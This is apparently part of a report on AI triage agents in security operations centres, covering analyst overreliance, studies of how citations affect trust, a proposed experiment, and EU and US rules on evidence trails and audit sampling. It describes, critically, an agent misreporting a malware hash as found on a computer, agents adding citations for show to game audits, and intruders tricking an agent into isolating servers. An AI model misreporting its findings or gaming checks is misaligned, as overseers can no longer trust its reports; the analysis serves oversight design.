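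Analysts then used the agent much more. Its share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Analysts kept at least one of the agent's screenshots in 95 of the 105 tickets after the change. The median similarity between the draft and the final report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, on a scale where a report written from scratch scores about 50%.

But only three tickets came before the change, so the earlier median means almost nothing. Analysts also became able to write their own instructions for the agent, and the researchers released a new report layout in July. Median similarity was 98.2% for tickets with an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% for tickets with the original ones. The researchers saw attitudes change soon after the screenshots appeared, so the screenshots probably helped, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the other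 changes.

Reuse also doesn't show that analysts checked the evidence. They may have kept the screenshots because they had studied them, or because a report with screenshots looks complete and satisfies a supervisor.

A genuine screenshot can still mislead. In one ticket, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that tells visitors their internet address. The detection rule flags such contact because some password-stealing malware uses these services. The alert linked, as background, to a VirusTotal page for one such program, identified by its hash. The agent looked up the hash and reported the malware as if it had been found on the computer, although the agent also wrote in the same draft that no matching program had run there.

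A screenshot of that lookup would have shown real malware and a real hash. To spot the mistake, the analyst had to notice that nothing connected the hash to this computer. Under the six tests, the evidence existed but didn't support the claim. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

### Deleted doubts

The agent called 40 alerts uncertain. In 26 of those tickets, analysts deleted the stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. They often had a good reason. Fifteen of the 26 alerts concerned Cloudflare tunnels, and the analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices. The agent had no tool for finding this out.

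That knowledge makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't show who set up a particular tunnel. If the final report omits both the agent's doubt and the analyst's reason for dismissing it, someone who reads the ticket later sees an unqualified benign verdict and can't tell whether the analyst found new evidence or relied on experience. The software should keep the agent's original draft next to the report, as Banstola and colleagues did for their research, and ask the analyst for a short reason when they remove a stated doubt. "Students often run these tunnels" would let a reviewer judge whether the reason still applied.

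### Faster and more accurate, but on which alerts?

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports more favourable results. It randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to work either with Dropzone AI or by hand. Those using the agent were 22% more accurate and 45% faster in one scenario, and 29% more accurate and 61% faster in the other.

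Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the accuracy scores as 97% against 86% in the first scenario and 85% against 81% in the second. These are relative improvements of about 13% and 5%, well below the advertised 22% and 29%. The advertised figures may come from a different scoring method, but the published summaries don't explain the gap.

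The two organisations also describe the sponsorship differently. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) calls Dropzone AI a corporate member that supported the project without influencing its content, while Dropzone AI writes that it commissioned the study. Buyers should know that the seller of the tested product helped bring about the study, although sponsorship doesn't make the results wrong.

The choice of alerts matters more here because it prevents the study from measuring overreliance. One alert concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud, and the other a series of failed logins to Microsoft accounts. Both had already passed initial triage, and analysts had to confirm a malicious finding. The published accounts don't mention any deliberately wrong verdicts from the agent. If the agent was right, an analyst who copied its conclusion would score as well as one who checked every record.

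Virtualization Review suggests that analysts can use an agent without relying on it too much, since both groups reported about the same confidence, between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4. But an analyst can feel equally sure after an hour of searching and after reading a good summary, so overreliance has to be measured in cases where the agent is wrong.

The time savings are more believable, and a small earlier experiment also found them. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou handled eight tickets from the university's SOC both by hand and with an early version of the agent, and reported a time saving of about 40%. Much of that saving came from the four tickets they worked by hand first. A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt at each ticket, which took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the agent. That is still 37% less time, but the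 figure comes from two people who had built the tool.

### Why analysts stop checking

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who worked in SOCs at 17 organisations and had used language models. In almost every interview, overreliance got the highest risk rating of the five dangers the researchers asked about, above invented information. A few people admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. The true number may be higher, since people rarely like to admit this.

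They blamed time pressure, tiredness and the feeling that the AI shared responsibility for the decision. One SOC manager described a gradual change in which the tool works well for a while, someone skips a review because it is easier, and after enough skipped reviews the model is making the decisions, although nobody decided that it should.

Many of them wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources, but others doubted that this would help. One analyst warned that citations aren't always reliable, and an engineer pointed out that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot such errors, which is a problem because many SOCs hope to give these tools to junior staff.

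Using a second model as the reviewer may reproduce the problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models program code with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, partly because the models looked for the check and found it. The same pattern appeared in Microsoft's trial, where people were far more likely to miss the attack when given false reassurance than when working on their own.

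Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step, then showing the model which were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. For another, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, so bias alone doesn't explain why they accept wrong advice. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

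In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, adding an explanation to the AI's answer didn't reduce overreliance, but on harder mazes it did, because following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Making the explanations easier to follow reduced overreliance further, as did a larger reward for correct answers.

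A simplified version of the same reasoning applies to a SOC. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, d the chance that checking would reveal the error, L the loss from missing it, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

The analyst can check claim 2 in the FIN-22 report, that a spreadsheet application launched the script, by opening R3 and reading one field. This takes seconds and would almost certainly expose a mistake. Claim 6, that no other machine had contacted the address, is much harder to check because the analyst has to establish what the empty search covered. A pointer to R8 alone saves little of that work. Stating what the search covered and running a control search in advance would save much more.

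One fake login page can confirm that an email is malicious, but no single file in the folder can prove that an email is harmless. This may partly explain why analysts accept benign verdicts so easily. Microsoft's trial wasn't designed to test this explanation, and the stated 95% accuracy probably influenced them too.

Making people do more work before they see the AI's answer can also help. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research in which measures such as a forced wait made people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on correct advice. Participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so analysts will probably complain if a SOC hides the AI's verdicts during review.

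### Do sources help people catch errors?

The most relevant experiments on sources used members of the public. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI, half of which were wrong. The researchers had prepared the answers in 2024, mostly with GPT-4o. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI.

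| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than correct ones. Adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, but adding an explanation as well removed most of that benefit. Even with sources alone, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

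Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, although each had four questions with links. Sources made people more confident in their final answers, including when the AI was wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The malware report about the Windows computer contained such a contradiction.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked. Some saw relevant links with the answers, some saw links taken at random from other people's questions, and some saw none. People trusted answers with links more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones.

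Participants checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering over a link counted as a check. When they did check random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without links. So checking bad citations can keep them from making an answer more convincing.

Analysts have training, professional responsibility and a reason to care about the answer, so they may well check more often than the people in the two studies. Still, the studies suggest that a pointer can reassure people who never open it. A SOC should have its software log which cited records the analyst opened before closing the case. The log would not prove that the analyst read them carefully, but it would identify cases in which nobody opened any record and so nobody checked the evidence.

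### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tested whether security analysts catch more wrong verdicts when only the quality of the evidence pointers changes. Microsoft's trial included wrong verdicts but no pointers, and the university study provided screenshots but had no comparison group working at the same time. Ding and colleagues came closest by comparing relevant and random citations, but they measured trust among the general public. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment with junior and senior analysts under time pressure that varies reasoning, citations and stated confidence. Unless separate groups were used to vary these three factors, the experiment could not isolate the effect of the citations.

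A better test would give every group the same alerts, verdicts and wording, and vary only what the pointers lead to:

| Group | Pointers in the report |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Real records that have little to do with the claims |
| C | The records behind each claim |
| D | The records behind each claim, with the relevant field marked and any gaps in the search stated |

Some verdicts would have to be wrong, including several dismissals of real attacks, and the records given to groups C and D would have to reveal the mistakes. For example, a report might state that no other machine had contacted an address in 30 days, while the record shows that the search covered only seven. A fifth group would investigate the same alerts without a verdict, to show how many attacks analysts catch on their own. The researchers would measure missed attacks, false alarms, time taken and which records each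 analyst opened.

The test would need more analysts than Microsoft's did. If good pointers cut missed attacks from 46% to 30% and each analyst saw one false dismissal, the researchers would need about 140 analysts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer analysts by showing each one more false dismissals, but the analysts would soon notice that the agent was unreliable and start checking everything.

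If analysts in groups C and D missed as many attacks as those in group A, a SOC could no longer count on pointers to make a hurried review safe, though pointers would still be useful to an auditor who has a week to examine one case.

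## What should a requirement for evidence trails say, and who could impose it?

An auditor can spend a week on one case only if somebody kept its evidence trail. Whether anybody does currently depends mostly on the SOC's habits and on what the vendor's product stores. A SOC could require trails in its own policy, and a buyer, insurer, regulator or court could demand them from outside.

### Policies, contracts and insurance

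A SOC can adopt a rule on evidence trails in an afternoon, but the people who have to follow the rule also enforce it, so they can quickly drop it when alerts pile up. A rule also can't recover queries that the product never stored, so the SOC has to agree with the vendor on query storage before it buys.

Contracts probably offer the most leverage for now. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, includes supply-chain security among its minimum measures, and Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* describes this as the way the directive reaches suppliers. A promise that "every verdict is traceable to evidence" would be hard to enforce, though. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it names the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. A contract clause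 in that form might read:

> In each calendar month, the agent must not close an alert under closure policy version 3 until every search on the policy's list has finished. The vendor's software writes a receipt for each search, and the buyer's SIEM writes the query log. The vendor must hand over the receipts within five working days of a request. A single closure before every listed search has finished breaches this clause. If either record is missing, the parties must treat the affected closures as undecided and investigate them again.

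A buyer can prove a breach of the requirement from a single closure if the SIEM's query log is complete and shows that a required search never ran. To prove compliance, the buyer needs more than one closure's log, including an independent record that would reveal any closure the vendor's software left out.

An insurer could charge less to companies that keep trails, or refuse to pay for a breach unless the company provides its trail. Refusing to pay seems too harsh, since a company could lose its cover because a log expired. Asking about trails on the application form would be a better start. Insurers see losses at many companies, so they could also find out whether companies with trails lose less.

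### What companies must report under NIS2

Article 23 of NIS2 (European Union, 2022) sets deadlines for organisations classed as essential or important to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people.

| Deadline | What the organisation must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | An early warning, stating where applicable whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries |
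| 72 hours after becoming aware of the incident | A first assessment of severity and impact, with technical signs of the intrusion if available |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | A detailed description, the likely threat or root cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border impact |

If the incident is still going on at the last deadline, the organisation sends a progress report then and a final report within a month of handling the incident.

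Article 23 doesn't require the organisation to submit or keep the queries and records behind these statements, so a report could cover every item in the table without pointing to any evidence. The organisation also doesn't have to name a culprit, so an agent that drafts these reports has no reason to suggest one.

The European Commission could change this without a new directive, because Article 23 lets it specify the type of information and the format of a notification. It is legally unclear whether that power covers a full trail. Member states can also require organisations to use certified security products, and a certification scheme could require receipts.

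Even without such a rule, a company may need the trail to show that it met the deadlines. If an agent wrongly closes an alert on Monday and an analyst reopens it on Thursday, the company and the regulator may disagree about when the company "became aware". Brömme points out that a preserved timeline helps establish when an organisation detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage. The trail can't decide the legal question of when the company became aware.

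Vendors have their own reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with the first warning due within 24 hours. This requirement could apply to a vendor if intruders exploited a flaw in its agent, but not if the agent merely dismissed an attack.

### Does the EU AI Act cover these agents?

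The Act's record-keeping duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, and a typical SOC agent isn't one. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. In general, systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

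Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026, and the draft examples in its *Critical Infrastructure* treat a system that monitors an energy grid's networks for intrusions as out of scope.

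Some agents could still fall under the Act. The table draws on the amended Act, further draft examples in the European Commission's *Employment* and *Law Enforcement*, and Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026).

| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors a company's networks and alerts its staff | No, if it serves only cybersecurity |
| Disconnects computers that control a physical process | Unclear, since the amended definition covers components whose failure endangers health and safety |
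| Provides security inside a product under EU safety law | Possibly, according to the draft guidelines |
| Monitors employees to inform decisions about their jobs | Possibly, although incidental monitoring is out of scope |
| Judges for the police whether digital evidence is authentic | Yes, according to a draft example |

The employment examples don't include a security investigation. Checking one user's sign-ins in the FIN-22 case looks incidental, but scoring staff as possible insider threats might not be.

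Where Article 12 does apply, it requires logging but doesn't specify which records are needed to settle a particular claim. Technical standards may supply some of that detail. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and that a European one was awaiting approval.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. That duty wouldn't apply if an ordinary SOC agent dismissed an attack.

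Neither Article 23 of NIS2 nor the AI Act therefore requires a company to keep an evidence trail for an ordinary SOC agent.

### What would a US court ask for?

US federal courts don't yet have a specific rule for AI-generated evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. This covers a security expert who relies on an agent's report, but it doesn't clearly cover a technician who typed in a question, printed the answer and knows nothing about how the system works.

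Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. After public comment, the committee responsible revised the draft but recommended taking no action yet (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026 (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small conference on the draft that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was still more than three years from taking effect.

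Lawyers disagree about whether the rule is necessary. The American Bar Association calls it redundant because the existing rules on experts handle complex computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI output already reaches courts without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

Under the revised draft, the party offering the AI output would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

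A trail for FIN-22 would help establish the facts and how the agent applied its method to them. It wouldn't show that the method is reliable. That requires test results, such as the share of attacks the agent misses. A company could avoid much of this difficulty by having a human examiner draw a conclusion from the stored records and testify to it. The company might then not need to present the agent's verdict in court, but the examiner would still need the records.

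### A requirement in four tiers

Brömme recommends matching the evidence a company preserves to the risk of each action, because preserving everything to the same standard adds cost and exposes more personal data. A requirement could start with four rules for every investigation:

- The software, not the model, stores each query and its result, including searches that failed or found nothing.
- Every factual claim has a pointer to a stored record, so an outsider can run the six tests.
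- The trail names the model and its version, and keeps the agent's original report alongside any edited one.
- Somebody who doesn't operate the agent holds a copy of the latest hash.

The table adds further rules according to what the SOC does with the verdict.

| Action | What the trail must also contain | Who checks it | Closed alerts to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | A harmless explanation from a source the intruder couldn't write to, or a finished search for every item on the SOC's list, with its coverage and a control search | Software before closure, then an analyst who audits a sample without seeing the verdict | 300 at random each quarter and after each model change |
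| Isolating a machine | A record of suspicious activity from a source outside that machine, and instructions for reconnecting it | Software before isolation and an analyst within an hour, or an analyst first for critical machines | All those on that machine in the past 30 days |
| Reporting to a regulator | Copies of all cited records, the time the SOC learned each fact, and a list of open questions | An analyst who didn't work on the case opens every cited record, and a named manager signs the report | All those on affected machines and accounts since the first sign of intrusion, or a random 300 if there are more |
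| Naming a culprit | The level of attribution, a confidence level for each claim, and the evidence for and against each alternative | Two people, at least one from outside the SOC | The same as for a regulator, plus all those that share an address, file or tool with the case |

Nobody has tested this scheme in a working SOC, and the one-hour and 30-day limits are judgement calls.

This scheme requires less evidence to isolate a machine than to close an alert, although isolation does more immediate harm. The user of a wrongly isolated machine will complain within minutes, whereas a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed. For FIN-22, the firewall record R5 would be enough to justify isolation.

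If the agent is allowed to isolate machines on weak evidence, intruders could create suspicious traffic to make it cut off a payment server. The SOC therefore needs a list of critical machines that the agent can't isolate without approval.

No SOC could finish the full trail for a regulator within 24 hours, so the early warning should need only a pointer to the evidence for each stated fact, with the rest due by the final report. Companies have little reason to wait for certainty, because under EU law (Article 23) notifying an incident doesn't in itself increase liability.

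### How many closed alerts should a SOC audit?

Let p be the true share of closures that are wrong. A random sample of n closures contains no wrong ones with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For n = 300, p is 0.99%. If 1% or more of the closures were wrong, a sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no wrong closures. Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same value for p.

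The last column below assumes 16 minutes per alert, about what a manual investigation took in the university's small pilot.

| Closures audited, none wrong | True error rate is below | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 16 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 80 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 800 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8,000 hours |

The limit rises to about 1.6% if the auditor finds one wrong closure among 300, and to about 2.6% if the auditor finds three. The total number of alerts hardly affects the required sample size unless that total is small, so a SOC that closes 25,000 alerts a day needs about the same sample as one that closes 25,000 a year.

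At 25,000 closures a day, an error rate below 1% still allows almost 250 wrong ones. A bigger problem is that attacks are rare. At roughly the supercomputing centre's rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 300 contains no attacks about 97% of the time, so almost any agent would pass an audit that counted only missed attacks.

The auditor should therefore check whether the trail for each closed alert justified closing it. An agent that investigated nothing would fail this check even if every alert in the sample was harmless.

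To measure missed attacks, the SOC needs alerts that it knows are attacks. It could prepare 300 of these and replay them among the normal alerts. If the agent closes none of them, it probably misses fewer than 1% of attacks like those. An agent that missed attacks at the rate AIDA did on ALERT-BENCH would wrongly close about nine. The result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, so the SOC should include attacks that leave few obvious traces, such as those using stolen passwords.

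The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every wrong closure. If they recognise only half, a clean sample of 300 puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 2%. The SOC can estimate the share they recognise by adding some deliberately faulty closures to the auditors' queue and counting how many they catch.

A purely random sample will consist mostly of alerts from the noisiest detection rules. The SOC should draw a separate sample of alerts that the agent closed because its searches returned nothing, since agents in ALERT-BENCH did worst on these cases.

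### Costs and objections

Every extra step gives the intruder time during a fast attack, but most of these steps are very quick. The main cryptographic operations in Xing and colleagues' prototype, which signs chat records, took a few milliseconds or less. At the speed Hu and colleagues reported, a model judge would check all eight claims in the FIN-22 report in about six seconds. Delays that short would have made no difference at Capita, where the intruder took hours to gain control of an administrator account. Waiting for a person could cause a serious delay, so the scheme lets the agent isolate most machines before an analyst looks.

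Storage costs depend mainly on the size of the search results. If an average investigation returned one megabyte, the supercomputing centre would store 25 gigabytes a day, or about nine terabytes a year. A SOC could save space by keeping only the cited records, but then reviewers couldn't see whether the agent had ignored evidence against its verdict. A reasonable compromise is to keep complete results until the next audit ends, and cited records for longer.

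Privacy is a harder problem, because the trail includes employees' emails and sign-ins. Brömme advises keeping such content in the company's own controlled storage and giving outsiders only hashes. Even a hash can reveal a short record, because somebody could hash every employee's name and look for a match. The software should therefore add a secret random value before hashing.

Deleting trails early protects employees but may destroy the only explanation of a wrongly closed investigation. A SOC should therefore base the retention period partly on how long intrusions typically go unnoticed. The requirement can't remove this conflict, and a company with staff in several countries will need legal advice on it.

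Agents may also add citations for show. If the requirement counts citations, vendors will supply plenty of them, which will raise their advertised scores. The audit should instead count the closures that the cited records justify, judged against an independent list of required evidence. A vendor that knows the list can still tune its agent to satisfy it and do little else.

Nobody holds human analysts to this standard, which is the fairest objection to requiring evidence trails from agents. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' test often couldn't explain their correct decisions. But an analyst can answer questions later, and different analysts tend to make different mistakes. One agent may handle every alert, so an intruder who finds a cover story that works can keep using it. Software can also record an agent's searches with little effort, while an analyst would have to stop and write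 them down.

The audit should cover closures by both people and the agent. A SOC can mix them in one sample, hide who made each decision, and judge them all by the same test. If the agent's closures do better on that test, a rule that slows down only the agent could leave the company less safe.
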